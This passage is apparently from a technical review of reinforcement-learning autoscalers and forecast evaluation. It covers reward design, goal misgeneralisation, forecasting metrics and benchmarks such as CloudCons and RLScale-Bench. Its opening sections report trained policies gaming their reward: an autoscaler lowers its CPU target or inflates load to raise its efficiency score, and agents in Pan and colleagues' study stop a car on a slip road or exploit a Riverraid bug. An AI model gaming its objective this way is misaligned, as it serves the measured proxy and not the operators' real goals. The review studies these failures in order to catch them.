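The agent can also raise its efficiency score by moving the target instead of using fewer machines. The trained policy chose the 30% target in most intervals, with every seed and on both test clusters, while CPU use averaged 15.8%. At that level of use, the formula gives an efficiency score of 0.92 for a 30% target, 0.63 for 50%, 0.31 for 70% and 0.11 for 90%, even though the machines are equally idle in all four cases.

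In one of the paper's comparisons, the efficiency term ranks two policies in the wrong order. A variant that saw only the latest minute of measurements, instead of the last eight, picked the 90% target and ran at about 56% CPU. It used 7.4 replicas, compared with 24.5 for the full version on the same traffic, and its average latency stayed within the 50-millisecond limit in 97.7% of intervals. Yet its efficiency score, calculated from those averages, is about 0.63, while the full version scores about 0.92 with nearly idle machines. The scores are approximate because averages hide spikes, but the gap between them is wide.

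It is less clear whether the loophole caused the policy to favour a 30% target. Latency has more than twice the weight of efficiency in the reward, and a low target leaves spare capacity, so the policy might have settled on 30% anyway. Retraining with a simple penalty per replica would show whether the loophole was the cause. The agent had another unusual control, a multiplier that let it admit two or three times the recorded traffic. Extra load raises CPU use, so the agent could approach a high target without removing any replicas.

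### What happens as agents become more capable

A reward with a loophole can look sound while the policies trained on it are too weak to find the loophole. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this in four simulated environments: road traffic, COVID response, insulin dosing for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each environment, they defined a true reward and one or more flawed proxies, nine in all. They trained agents on a proxy and scored them on the true reward. To vary capability, they changed network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As further checks, they varied training time, action precision and observation quality.

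In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, typically while the proxy reward rose. In four of those five, the fall came with an abrupt change in behaviour at some network size. The clearest case is a motorway with a slip road, where the true reward depends on commuting time and the proxy uses average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the car they controlled into the traffic, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road. This raised the average speed because merging cars no longer slowed the motorway traffic, but the true reward fell because the people in the stopped car never got to work.

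Pan and colleagues sort the proxies by type. Four gave the right considerations the wrong weights, and only one of these went wrong as networks grew. Four measured the wrong thing, such as speed instead of commuting time, and three of these went wrong. The ninth, which measured speed on only part of the road, also went wrong. With so few cases, the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds for autoscalers, using CPU utilisation as a stand-in for cost would be more worrying than setting the penalty for missed SLOs slightly too low. One Atari proxy did no damage as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward improved at first and then fell.

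Checking whether the proxy and the true reward were correlated would not have caught most of these cases. Across 30 runs of each policy, the two were positively correlated in most of the environments, often strongly, even where the agents went on to exploit the difference. Automatic detectors did little better. The researchers tested three detectors, which were meant to flag bad policies by measuring how differently they acted from a trusted policy in the same situations. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where random guessing would score 50%.

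The researchers designed these proxies to be wrong, so five in nine doesn't estimate how often real rewards fail. The "true" goal is also debatable in some cases. In the insulin case, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which counts as a failure only because the true reward was the cost to a poor patient. The abrupt changes are harder to dismiss, so a team that gives its scaling policy a larger network, or lets it change five replicas at a time instead of two, should repeat its behavioural tests even if the reward is unchanged and the old policy passed.

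*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) explains why a reward's correlation with the goal is weak protection. It defines reward hacking as a correlation that holds in the situations a reference policy visits but breaks down once training optimises the proxy. The paper proposes penalising a policy for reaching situations that the reference policy rarely reaches. In tests that included traffic, COVID and insulin environments, this worked better than the more common penalty on unusual actions. The distinction matters for autoscaling because a policy can take ordinary actions, such as removing one replica now and then, and still reach a state that would never occur under the HPA.

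Recent evidence in autoscaling comes from Su and colleagues, who changed one part of the reward at a time for a text-generation service with their prompted language model. Shifting weight from latency to cost raised the 99th-percentile latency by 27.4%. Replacing a quadratic latency penalty with a linear one raised it by 6.6%, which is within the 8% variation between seeds.

Their reward also adds a bonus for large actions while latency is over its limit, and removing the bonus made latency 11.4% worse. But the bonus depends only on the size of a change, not its direction, so removing a replica from each stage of the service earns the same bonus as adding one. The reward's other terms evidently made up for this in the tests, though a learning algorithm that searched more thoroughly might still find a case where they don't.

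### Goal misgeneralisation

A correct reward can still produce a policy with the wrong aim if two aims earn the same return throughout training. In the standard demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards only reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end, still skilfully avoiding obstacles and enemies.

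The reward was correct, because agents were rewarded only for getting the coin, and they did so reliably in training. But going right had always led to the coin, so nothing in training favoured one goal over the other. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the agents much less likely to go right instead of getting the coin.

"Goal" here means the result that a policy's behaviour reliably brings about, and does not imply desire. A sceptic could call this failure ordinary overfitting to a misleading cue, and for a small scaling policy the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. The separate name is useful because the policy looks competent even as it fails. An operator will switch off a policy that thrashes, but may assume that one scaling smoothly at the wrong time has information they lack.

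For the example service, the misleading cue could be the time of day. Suppose its policy observes both the request rate and the time, and trains on weekday traffic, which climbs at nine and falls at six. It could learn to scale with either one. Training favours the time, because new replicas take a minute to start and a policy that adds them just before nine avoids the morning queue.

On a public holiday, that policy runs six replicas for almost no traffic, which only wastes money. It does worse during a sales campaign at midnight, when 600 requests a minute arrive and two replicas are running. The service misses its SLO at every step, and the hour's return is −240 − 4.8 = −244.8. With six replicas, the return would have been about −14.4, minus any penalty for a queue at the start. The reward is correctly higher for six replicas, so rewriting it would not help.

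Real designs include such cues. *Learning to Remember* feeds its policy two numbers that encode the time within the simulated day. The paper does not show that the policy depends on them, and its attention to recent load may keep the risk small. However, the test days come from the same recording as the training data, so they are unlikely to reveal such a dependence. Changing the clock inputs while keeping the traffic the same would reveal it. Shifting the clock in training episodes discourages the dependence, just as moving the coin does in the game levels. Removing the hour from the inputs is simpler, but the policy could then no longer use the time to add capacity before traffic rises each morning.

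### Checking the reward before training

Engineers can find many reward errors with a spreadsheet before they train anything. They write out a few hypothetical hours of operation, ask the designers to rank them by preference, and then calculate each hour's return. The table shows this exercise for the example service, whose reward subtracts 0.01 per replica and 1 per missed SLO at each 15-second step.

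| Imagined hour | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Three replicas, SLO missed for one minute | −7.2 − 4 | −11.2 |
| Five replicas, no misses | −12 | −12.0 |
| Ten replicas, no misses | −24 | −24.0 |
| Five replicas, slow requests take 510 ms for three minutes | −12 − 12 | −24.0 |
| Five replicas, every request takes 20 seconds for three minutes | −12 − 12 | −24.0 |
| One replica, SLO missed all hour | −2.4 − 240 | −242.4 |

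The last row is where it should be. The three rows at −24 are a problem because few designers would consider wasted money, an unnoticed delay and a three-minute outage equally bad. A penalty that grows with latency would give them different scores.

The reward's weights, 0.01 for each replica-step and 1 for each missed step, imply a price for a violation. The reward penalises one missed step as much as 100 replica-steps, so a missed minute counts the same as running one replica for 100 minutes. If a replica costs 5 cents an hour, the implied price is about 8 cents per minute of slow service. Designers may well have approved these weights even if they would never agree to that price.

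The same conversion works for penalties on changing the replica count. *SIMPPO* subtracts 1, the maximum reward for a single step, when a policy scales down and then up in consecutive steps. This discourages pointless swings, but it also penalizes a policy for adding replicas back when traffic jumps just after a removal.

Another useful check is to score policies that no one would deploy, such as always running one replica, always running the maximum, never changing anything, or acting at random. If one of them scores close to the trained policy, there is a problem with the reward or the training. For the serverless autoscaler, the obvious candidate is an HPA with its target fixed at 30%, the setting that the trained policy chose most of the time. The paper instead compared its policy with an HPA fixed at 50%.

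The list should also include broken services. FIRM counts the SLO as met when no messages arrive, which is reasonable for an idle service but also gives credit to one that has failed. *AWARE* defines SP as 1 whenever the measured value is below the objective. This is right for latency, but the paper also allows throughput objectives. Under the literal definition, a service that must handle 100 requests a second but handles only 60 gets an SP of 1. The mistake is probably in the text and not in the code, but testing one failing case would reveal it in either.

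Such lists contain only the behaviour that someone thought of, and training explores far more. Pan and colleagues trained Riverraid agents to survive without shooting, and some found a simulator bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely. After training, the episodes with the highest returns therefore deserve as close a look as the worst ones.

### Constraint or penalty

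Designers who accept Khilji and colleagues' objection to putting the SLO in a sum can treat it as a constraint instead, minimising the cost of replicas subject to a fixed limit on the number of steps that miss the SLO. Savings on replicas then cannot make up for exceeding the limit.

The usual reply is that a well-chosen penalty leads to the same policy. Suppose the limit for the example service is two missed steps an hour, and the designers have three options:

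| Replicas | Replica cost | Missed steps | Return with a penalty of 1 per miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.0 | 0 | −12.0 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 1 | −10.6 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 4 | −11.2 |

The constraint selects four replicas, the cheapest option within the limit. Any penalty between 0.8 and 2.4 per miss does the same, including the current value of 1, so the reply is correct for this hour. In a slightly quieter hour, three replicas might miss three steps instead of four, with all else equal. The return for three replicas would then be −10.2, and a penalty of 1 would select them and break the limit. A penalty of 2 would work in both hours. The safe range also depends on the price of a replica, so a penalty that works now may become too low if the price rises.

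Many algorithms for constrained problems use a penalty internally, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it while the policy is below the limit. The designers specify how many misses they will accept, and the algorithm sets the size of the penalty. This is an advantage because people can usually say how many slow minutes a month they would tolerate, but few can say how many extra replica-steps they would use to avoid one.

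When the example service jumps from 400 to 600 requests a minute, even an instant autoscaler has about twelve missed steps. If the constraint allows only two misses in any hour, the policy can meet it only with spare capacity bought in advance, and the algorithm will keep raising the penalty until the policy runs near its maximum all day. A monthly limit avoids this, but it would also let the policy use up all its allowed misses in one bad evening. Training enforces either limit only on average and only for training traffic.

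Designers can prevent failures they cannot accept by putting a rule outside the policy. For example, they could let the learned policy add replicas to the HPA's recommendation but never go below it. This would give up much of the saving that motivated the learned policy, since it could never cost less than the HPA, but no error in its reward could leave the service with fewer replicas than the HPA would have provided.

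## Forecasting benchmarks: when lower error does not mean better decisions

A forecaster's loss measures its prediction error, unlike the losses in reinforcement learning, so a lower loss should lead to better capacity decisions, and often does. But the usual error measures penalise a forecast equally for being too low or too high by the same amount.

### Sixty minutes of traffic

Suppose the example service receives 100 requests a minute for an hour, except for one minute in the middle when it receives 400. Each replica serves 100 requests a minute, and the scaling rule starts just enough replicas to meet the forecast, early enough for them to be ready. The table compares four forecasters by mean absolute error, which is the average size of their errors, whether too high or too low.

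| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Requests beyond capacity | Replica-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100 | 5.0 | 300 | 60 |
| 120, and 400 for the spike | 19.7 | 0 | 122 |
| 80, and 400 for the spike | 19.7 | 0 | 63 |
| The previous minute's value | 10.0 | 300 | 63 |

The forecaster with the lowest error causes the longest delays. It leaves 300 requests in a queue, and because its single replica can only just keep up with normal traffic, the queue never drains. Every request for the rest of the hour waits about three minutes. The second forecaster has four times the error. It leaves no queue but uses twice as many replica-minutes.

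The third has the same error as the second at about half the cost, because forecasts of 80 and 100 both round up to one replica. In *CLOUDADV*, Bell, Carfi and colleagues (2026) use the term "decision alignment" for this idea that a forecast is good enough if it leads to the right action, while even a small error does harm if it changes the action. Their system recommends sizes for virtual machines, which are software computers that share physical hardware. In a trial on seven of them, a pretrained forecaster did not have the lowest error on every measure, but it often led to the same recommendations as models trained separately for each machine. Some of that agreement comes from the sizing rule, which uses the higher of past and forecast peak demand, so a forecast below the past peak does not affect the recommendation.

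Squaring the errors helps a little. The root mean squared error is 38.7 for the first forecaster and 19.8 for the second, so it ranks those two correctly, but it still does not distinguish the second from the third.

### Pricing shortage and excess

A quantile forecast lets the designers put different prices on the two mistakes. The 0.9 quantile is the level that demand should stay at or below 90% of the time. To find the right quantile, consider adding one more unit of capacity. If demand turns out higher than the current capacity, the extra unit avoids the cost of a shortage, and otherwise it is wasted. Adding capacity pays until the two expected amounts are equal, which happens at

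best quantile = shortage cost / (shortage cost + excess cost)

If a missing unit costs nine times as much as a spare one, the best quantile to forecast is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. A model can learn this quantile by minimising the pinball loss, which multiplies each shortfall by 0.9 and each excess by 0.1. At this ratio, the hour costs 9 × 300 = 2,700 with the first forecaster and 59 × 20 = 1,180 with the second. The second is cheaper whenever a missing unit costs more than about four times as much as a spare one. However, the pinball loss would rank the third forecaster last, because it doesn't account for the scaling rule rounding up.

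Choosing a different quantile also cannot make up for missing information. If the forecaster has no warning of the spike, demand is 100 in 59 minutes out of 60, so 100 is the correct forecast for every quantile up to 0.983. Keeping four replicas all hour would be justified only if a unit of shortage counted more than 59 times as much as a unit of spare capacity. The formula also assumes that the damage grows in proportion to the shortage and ends when the minute does. But queues last beyond the minute that caused them, which is a reason to choose a higher quantile than that ratio alone suggests.

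Flunkert, Rebjock and colleagues (2020), in *A simple and effective predictive resource scaling heuristic for large-scale cloud applications*, set capacity to a chosen quantile of forecast demand. They order each increase earlier by the average start-up delay, typically a few minutes to half an hour, and earlier still when the cloud provider limits how many machines it can add at once. They report that similar heuristics scale more than 40,000 of Amazon's internal server groups. In simulations on six hours of data from 1,000 such groups, holding capacity at the maximum of the past day or week gave a lower median loss than using the forecasts, but larger extreme losses.

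Larumbe-Lizarraga, Pereira and Vaca-Rubio (2026), in *Goal-oriented probabilistic forecasting for dynamic PRB allocation in 5G networks*, penalised a shortage of radio capacity nine times as heavily as an excess. In one test period, a neural network had a higher average error than a classical statistical model (0.616 against 0.358) but a lower penalty (0.135 against 0.155). Most of the network's errors were overestimates, which were penalised less.

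Forecasting the 0.9 quantile brought a larger gain. In the week right after training, a network of the same type that did this had a cost of 0.081, compared with 0.133 for the original, even though its median forecast was slightly less accurate than the original's point forecast. A Transformer trained with pinball loss had both the lowest error and the lowest cost, 0.075. The paper reports a 43.6% reduction against "the strongest deterministic baseline", but the classical model had a lower cost than that baseline, and the reduction against the classical model is 36%. Neither of these two comparison models had a safety margin, which most operators would add.

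The Transformer's quantiles also became less accurate over time. Its 90% range contained the true demand 82.0% of the time in the first test week and 71.8% five weeks later. Someone therefore has to keep checking whether a model's 0.9 quantile covers 90% of cases.

### CloudCons

*CloudCons* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of whether more accurate forecasts improve decisions. The benchmark covers consolidation, which means packing virtual machines onto as few physical machines as possible. As in autoscaling, forecasts of demand determine capacity. But the number of virtual machines is given, and each placement stays fixed for 24 hours, whereas an autoscaler can adjust capacity within minutes. A missed peak is therefore harder to correct in *CloudCons* than in the example service.

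The data come from three cloud providers. The Huawei set mixes daily cycles with irregular light loads, and the Azure set has long flat stretches interrupted by sudden pulses. Two sets come from Google's cluster manager, Borg. Borg-d is mostly close to zero with constant jitter, and Borg-e follows a regular daily rhythm.

Zhang, Li and colleagues compared 14 forecasters on these data. Three are statistical models, four are neural networks trained on each dataset, and seven are foundation models, which learn from large collections of time series and forecast new ones without further training ("zero-shot"). For the decision test, each model forecast the next 24 hours of demand for every virtual machine from five days of history. Four packing methods, from a simple heuristic to an exact solver, then assigned the machines to servers so that the total forecast demand stayed within every server's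 capacity in every hour. A simulator then replayed the real demand on these placements.

The benchmark scores the results with five kinds of metric:

- forecast error
- resource efficiency, the share of the active machines' capacity in use
- load balance, the peak load relative to the average
- reliability, meaning how often and by how much demand exceeds capacity
- uncertainty, mainly whether the real load falls within the predicted range as often as it should

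Two foundation models had the lowest error, Chronos 2 on three datasets and TimesFM 2.5 on the fourth, and neither was trained on the data. Ranking the models by the quality of their decisions gives a different order. On Borg-e, nine of the models packed the virtual machines equally tightly, using 63.7% of capacity, so their reliability can be compared directly. In the table, an error of 1 means the model was only as accurate as a naive forecast.

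| Model | Type | Error relative to naive forecast | Time over capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai 2 | Foundation | 0.852 | 8.3% |
| Sundial | Foundation | 0.865 | 8.9% |
| PatchTST | Trained network | 0.870 | 10.0% |
| Kairos | Foundation | 0.884 | 7.0% |
| TFT | Trained network | 0.892 | 6.0% |
| DeepAR | Trained network | 0.909 | 4.2% |
| FlowState | Foundation | 0.959 | 8.3% |
| DLinear | Trained network | 0.977 | 6.4% |
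| AutoETS | Statistical | 0.987 | 3.8% |

The least accurate model had the fewest overloads, and the three most accurate were among those with the most. In a case study of five virtual machines on one physical machine, Moirai 2 and Sundial underestimated the joint peak, so the placement looked safe. AutoETS forecast a peak slightly above capacity and DeepAR followed the real peak closely, so either forecast would have ruled out the placement. A model can be more accurate over the whole day and still forecast too low in the peak hour, which determines whether the machines fit.

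The size of these differences is less certain than their direction. The 25 test scenarios for each dataset are overlapping 24-hour windows from the same two days, each starting an hour after the last, so one missed peak can count in many scenarios. The averages also appear to leave out zeros. AutoETS has a reported average of 3.8%, but it had no overloads with three of the packing methods and 3.8% with the fourth, so including the zeros would lower the average to about 1%. The accuracy scores for hourly data cover forecasts of 6 to 12 hours, while the packing needed 24-hour forecasts, so some of the mismatch between accuracy and packing results may come from this difference in forecast length.

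Results on the other datasets are mixed. On Azure, AutoETS and Chronos 2 both used 93.0% of capacity, and AutoETS had slightly fewer overloads (12.2% against 13.4%) even though its error was 42% larger. Accuracy did help on Borg-d, where, at about 86% of capacity, Chronos 2 had overloads 16.7% of the time, compared with 19.1% for the much less accurate AutoARIMA. *CloudCons* therefore supports the claim that accuracy can help but doesn't guarantee better decisions.

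In another experiment, which comes closer to isolating the effect of accuracy, Zhang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned three foundation models on each of the four datasets. The average error fell in all twelve cases, but overloads became more frequent in nine. For TOTO on Azure, the relative error dropped from 0.706 to 0.660 while overloads rose from 12.2% to 15.0%, with almost no change in the capacity used. In most of the nine cases, the packing also became tighter, probably because the cruder forecasts had left some accidental slack that the fine-tuned ones removed.

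Choosing a higher quantile deliberately restores slack. The researchers varied the quantile from 0.1 to 0.9 with the simplest packing method. As it rose, machines were less fully used and overloads became rarer. No model kept overloads below 1% of the time at quantiles under 0.8, and only a few did at 0.8 or above. On the Huawei and Azure data, a higher quantile cut overloads considerably with little loss of efficiency. When the models were compared at similar efficiency, none was best everywhere.

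They recommend quantiles of 0.4 to 0.6 where cost matters most and at least 0.8 for critical services. By the formula above, a quantile of 0.5 gives equal weight to a shortage and an excess, which few operators of a user-facing service would accept. These recommendations also do not transfer directly to autoscaling. Packing adds up the quantiles of many virtual machines, and if those machines peak at different times, the sum is much larger than the same quantile of their total demand. An autoscaler usually forecasts the total demand on one service, so it lacks that extra margin.

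### The same question for an autoscaler

Liu, Farkiani and colleagues (2026), in *BACC*, tested horizontal scaling itself, keeping the same forecaster but changing how the autoscaler used its forecasts. They simulated five serverless functions from Azure in 20 settings, with objectives for either latency or CPU use and a violation budget of either 5% or 1%. When the autoscaler set the number of replicas directly from the forecast, it missed the objective in 10 of the 20 settings.

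They then added a correction based on recent errors. After each five-minute window, the autoscaler divides the actual peak by the forecast peak and stores the ratio. For the next decision, it multiplies the forecast by a high quantile of the stored ratios. If that quantile is 1.2, a forecast of 400 requests a minute becomes 480, and the example service would run five replicas instead of four. With this correction, the autoscaler met the objective in all 20 settings, although the underlying forecasts were as accurate as before.

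But the correction was too cautious and left between 42% and 100% of the violation budget unused. When the margin could shrink while plenty of budget remained, the system used up to 35% fewer replicas and still met every objective. On the burstiest function, with a 5% latency budget, the plain forecast used 3.4 replicas on average, and 18.5% of requests failed or were slow. The complete system used 6.8 replicas and reduced that share to 4.0%.

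Replacing the forecaster had less effect. With Chronos-2 instead of a classical ARIMA model, the system again met all 20 objectives, and on four of the functions the number of replicas changed by at most 1.8%. On the bursty function, however, Chronos-2 needed fewer replicas for the 5% latency objective (5.7 against 6.8) but more for the matching CPU objective (9.1 against 7.0). For regular traffic, a team would probably gain more from improving the margin than from a better forecasting model.

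Kim, Wang and colleagues found something similar in 2016, in *Empirical Evaluation of Workload Forecasting Techniques for Predictive Cloud Resource Scaling*. They tested 21 predictors on synthetic job arrivals that grew, switched on and off, came in bursts or were random. On bursty arrivals, an ARIMA model was the most accurate. But when the autoscaler used forecasts both to add and to remove machines, under hourly billing, it missed more deadlines with ARIMA than with any of the other seven predictors with published results. With ARIMA, it missed 11.8% as many deadlines as a purely reactive autoscaler, compared with 5.1% for the second most accurate predictor.

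The paper reports that, for each traffic pattern, the predictor that did best on cost and deadlines was always among the three most accurate. Its results contain at least one exception, by a tiny margin, and cover only the eight predictors with good overall accuracy. It still seems a sensible rule of thumb to shortlist predictors by error and then choose among them by their scaling results.

The same experiments give the clearest evidence that forecasting is worthwhile. Using forecasts to scale both up and down cost 30% less on average than reactive scaling and missed 80% fewer deadlines. The cost saving came mostly from hourly billing, where keeping a machine for the next job avoids paying for a new hour. With billing by the minute, costs fell by 11% at most, but deadline misses still fell by 60% to 87%. Almost any reasonable forecast let the autoscaler act earlier, and the gain from this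 was much larger than the differences between good forecasters.

### Simple forecasts as a yardstick

An error figure also means little without the error of a trivial method to compare it with. In *Is Machine Learning Necessary for Cloud Resource Usage Forecasting?*, Christofidi, Papaioannou and Doudali (2023) studied LSTMs, the neural networks that many cloud researchers then favoured. They noticed that the forecasts closely resembled the real series shifted by one step, as if the network had learned to repeat the last value it saw. They therefore tried using the value from five minutes earlier as the forecast. For physical machines in a dataset from Alibaba, this method's average error was 6.97% for CPU use and below 4% for memory and disk.

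This works because the load on a machine rarely changes much in five minutes. Doudali later wrote on the blog Computer Architecture Today that the effect is stronger for whole machines than for single applications, whose use varies more. Doudali added that machine learning is still useful where patterns are less steady. The example service is a single application, so repeating the last value should work less well for it.

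Low error from the naive forecast, which repeats the last value, is also a warning for an autoscaler. Scaling to the last value is reactive scaling, which doesn't predict rises in load. A learned model with about the same error may not predict them either. Newer models do better than the LSTMs did. In *CloudCons*, the error of Chronos 2 was 12% to 31% below that of the naive forecast. DeepAR, a recurrent network like the LSTMs, had an error 55% above that of the naive forecast on the Huawei data.

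Where traffic repeats weekly, the previous week's traffic is a stronger baseline. Diao, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Algorithms for Intelligent Resource Scaling*, studied 400 customer clusters of Amazon Redshift, a data warehouse service, over three months. Forecasts based on the previous week's observations were within a factor of two of the true value for 60% to 80% of clusters when load was light, but were poor when load was high. Forecasts for light hours help in deciding when to release machines, while adding machines in time depends on forecasts for busy hours. Averaging the error over all hours would hide how poor the forecasts were at high load.

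No single model, whether statistical, neural or pretrained, consistently beat that baseline in the high-load hours. Combinations of models, with weights learned for this task, did. They cut the error by 38% to 77% on average for serverless clusters and by 12% to 56% for clusters of fixed size. These are large reductions in error in the hours that matter, but how many slow queries or idle machines they would prevent depends on the scaling rule.

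### What to report beside the error

A useful evaluation starts by comparing the forecast's error with the errors of two simple baselines, one that repeats the last value and one that uses the value from the same time last week. All three should be measured at the lead time the autoscaler needs, which is at least a minute for the example service. Even an almost perfect forecast for the next 15 seconds could come too late.

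The evaluation should split the error into shortage and excess, and report both separately for the busiest hours. If the model predicts quantiles, the evaluation should also report how often demand stayed below each one every week, to show any drift.

The most important figures come from running the forecasts through the actual scaling rule and counting replicas and missed objectives. Because any forecaster can avoid shortages by overestimating demand, testers should vary the safety margin and compare forecasters at the same average number of replicas. They should also report results for the worst hour.

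Two further runs show how much a better forecast could improve the results. In one, the rule receives the real future demand, and in the other it receives the last observed value. In the sixty-minute example, both runs use 63 replica-minutes, but 300 requests queue when the rule receives the last value and none queue when it receives the real demand. Avoiding that queue is the most any forecaster can add in this example, and the third forecaster in the table already does so with the same 63 replica-minutes and a mean absolute error of 19.7.

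## Tests on traffic shapes the policy was not trained on

A policy can earn a high return on its training traffic by relying on patterns that other traffic lacks, such as a rush at nine. Testing on held-out traffic can expose this, but what the test can reveal depends on which traffic is held out. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise deciding what will be new when the model is in use before deciding how to split the data.

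### What to hold out

For an autoscaler, the new thing may be next week's traffic, another service, or a traffic shape the policy has never met.

| Held out | Question the test answers | What usually stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Later hours or days | Will the policy still work next week? | The service, its users, the daily rhythm |
| Another service | Can one policy run several services? | The way testers generate the traffic |
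| A whole traffic shape | Can the policy handle an unfamiliar pattern? | The service and the simulator |

*Agar* (2026) describes an autoscaler that trains on six hours of traffic derived from Alibaba's records and then runs on the next two. Splitting the traffic by time suits a policy that operators retrain often, but it reveals little about how the policy would handle unusual days, because neighbouring hours tend to look alike.

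*SWIFT* (2026), a paper on workload forecasting, uses a harder test by training its model on Alibaba data from 2022 and then forecasting other datasets, including Google's, that have different sampling rates and usage patterns. The model beat the competing forecasters on all of them, but this doesn't show whether its errors were small enough for the forecasts to guide scaling.

*REACH* (2025) trains a task scheduler on traffic with distinct phases, then tests it on four traffic shapes held out of training: uniform, sinusoidal, bursty and Poisson (purely random) arrivals. On each of the four, at least 98.5% of the tasks that finished met their deadline, but the share that finished varied with the traffic. By this measure, a web service that dropped half its requests could still get a perfect score.

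The choice of split also determines how many independent cases a test contains. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 brain recordings from 30 people, which amount to 30 independent cases if the model is meant for new people. The example service makes a decision every 15 seconds, which gives 172,800 rows of data in a 30-day month. Those rows amount to 30 cases for a claim about new days and only one case for a claim about new services.

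### How test traffic leaks into training

Leakage means that information from the test data reaches the model before the test. In traffic data, this usually happens through overlapping windows. Suppose the example policy receives the last ten minutes of traffic, or 40 readings, at each decision. Two neighbouring windows then share 39 of their 40 readings. If a program shuffles all the windows and sets aside a random fifth for testing, nearly every test window will be almost identical to one in the training set.

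*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) measures the effect of overlap between windows of sensor data. When windows of 700 readings start one step apart, neighbouring windows overlap by 99.86%. Spacing the windows 100 steps apart instead of 2 lowered precision under a random split by a median of 0.256, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that drop came from having fewer training windows.

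Splitting the data in time order does not fully separate training data from test data, because windows can straddle the split. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, trained LSTMs on 1,462 days of temperatures, building the windows either before or after the split. With ten-fold cross-validation, which tests on each tenth of the data in turn, building the windows before the split lowered the apparent error by up to 20.5%. With a single split, the difference was usually below 5%. Ten folds have nine boundaries that windows can straddle instead of one, but few windows of ten days or less straddle a boundary between folds of 146 days, so something else probably contributed to the 20.5%.

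Another drawback of ten-fold cross-validation for autoscaling is that most folds train on traffic from after the test period. A single chronological split avoids both problems if the gap between the training and test data is at least as long as one window plus the forecast horizon.

Scaling the inputs can also leak information from the test data. Suppose training days peak at 500 requests a minute and a test day peaks at 800. Dividing everything by 800 keeps every input between 0 and 1, but in real use nobody would know that peak in advance. The engineers would divide by 500, and the policy would receive an input of 1.6, higher than any input in training.

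If engineers try twenty versions of a policy and keep the one that does best on the test traffic, they have used that traffic for tuning, and the policy's score on it will be too optimistic. Tuning the HPA's target on the test traffic gives the baseline the same unfair advantage.

Pretrained forecasters such as Chronos 2 may have been trained on public test data. *fev-bench* (2025) distinguishes exposure to the test values, which directly inflates accuracy, from exposure to earlier values of the same series, which only means that the series is no longer new to the model. One remedy it discusses is to submit forecasts before the true values exist. A team with its own service can do this easily by freezing the policy today and testing it on next month's traffic.

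### RLScale-Bench

The most direct test of autoscalers on new traffic shapes is RLScale-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues built around the simulator that supplied most of the example service's figures. They trained six reinforcement-learning algorithms on a single shape, a random walk between 30 and 250 requests a minute. Each algorithm had 50,000 steps, or about 208 simulated hours, and five seeds. They then ran the frozen policies on that shape and five others:

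- constant traffic of about 100 requests a minute
- a ten-minute cycle between 50 and 200
- a ramp from 50 to 250
- a low base with random bursts, between 50 and 300
- a flash crowd that jumps from 80 to 240 and back

Two baselines ran on the same traffic: an HPA with a 70% CPU target and a controller that acts at random. Each cell in the table lists the published cost in thousandths of a dollar, then the number of SLO violations, both averaged over five seeds.

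| Controller | Random walk (training) | Constant | Cycle | Ramp | Bursty | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPA | 3.2 / 10.8 | 2.2 / 0.0 | 2.5 / 0.0 | 3.3 / 0.0 | 2.5 / 30.0 | 2.1 / 15.0 |
| PPO | 3.6 / 12.6 | 3.1 / 0.0 | 3.4 / 0.0 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 3.1 / 13.7 | 3.0 / 19.1 |
| A2C | 4.2 / 12.9 | 3.2 / 0.0 | 3.6 / 0.1 | 3.7 / 0.2 | 3.8 / 12.4 | 3.6 / 23.3 |
| DQN | 3.6 / 31.2 | 3.1 / 0.1 | 3.4 / 5.3 | 3.9 / 6.1 | 2.9 / 17.4 | 3.1 / 32.5 |
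| SAC | 4.1 / 1.9 | 3.6 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 0.0 | 4.3 / 0.0 | 3.7 / 8.1 | 3.9 / 18.9 |
| TD3 | 5.2 / 475.2 | 5.2 / 0.5 | 5.2 / 452.1 | 5.2 / 593.2 | 5.2 / 75.0 | 5.2 / 180.0 |
| DDPG | 1.1 / 791.9 | 1.1 / 0.9 | 1.1 / 753.5 | 1.1 / 988.6 | 1.1 / 125.0 | 1.1 / 300.0 |
| Random actions | 5.9 / 115.7 | 5.9 / 0.1 | 5.9 / 152.3 | 5.9 / 216.2 | 5.9 / 33.4 | 5.9 / 68.8 |

PPO had no violations on constant, cyclical or ramp traffic. On bursty traffic it had 13.7, compared with 30.0 for the HPA, but cost 24% more. The HPA did badly on bursty traffic. Random actions avoided violations nearly as well, though they cost more than twice as much.

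### Which of its conclusions survive

Some of these violation counts don't fit the paper's own definition. A violation is a step that misses the SLO and each test lasts 240 steps, so no count should exceed 240, yet DDPG has 988.6 on the ramp. The HPA's 10.8 on the random walk is also impossible, because its reported spread across the five seeds is zero and five equal whole numbers cannot average 10.8. Perhaps each figure is an average over several much longer episodes, but the paper describes no such set-up. The counts still allow comparisons within a column, but they don't show how often a policy misses its SLO, because the number of steps is unclear. A count of 13.7 would be 5.7% of 240 steps but 1.4% of 989.

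The dollar totals are also wrong. At the stated price of $0.01 per replica per step, one replica costs $2.40 over 240 steps, but the table lists $0.0011. The relative costs seem sound. On constant traffic, the HPA costs exactly twice as much as DDPG, which always runs one replica. Under the simulator's CPU formula, one replica runs at 75% CPU at 100 requests a minute, which is above the target, so the HPA adds a second and keeps it.

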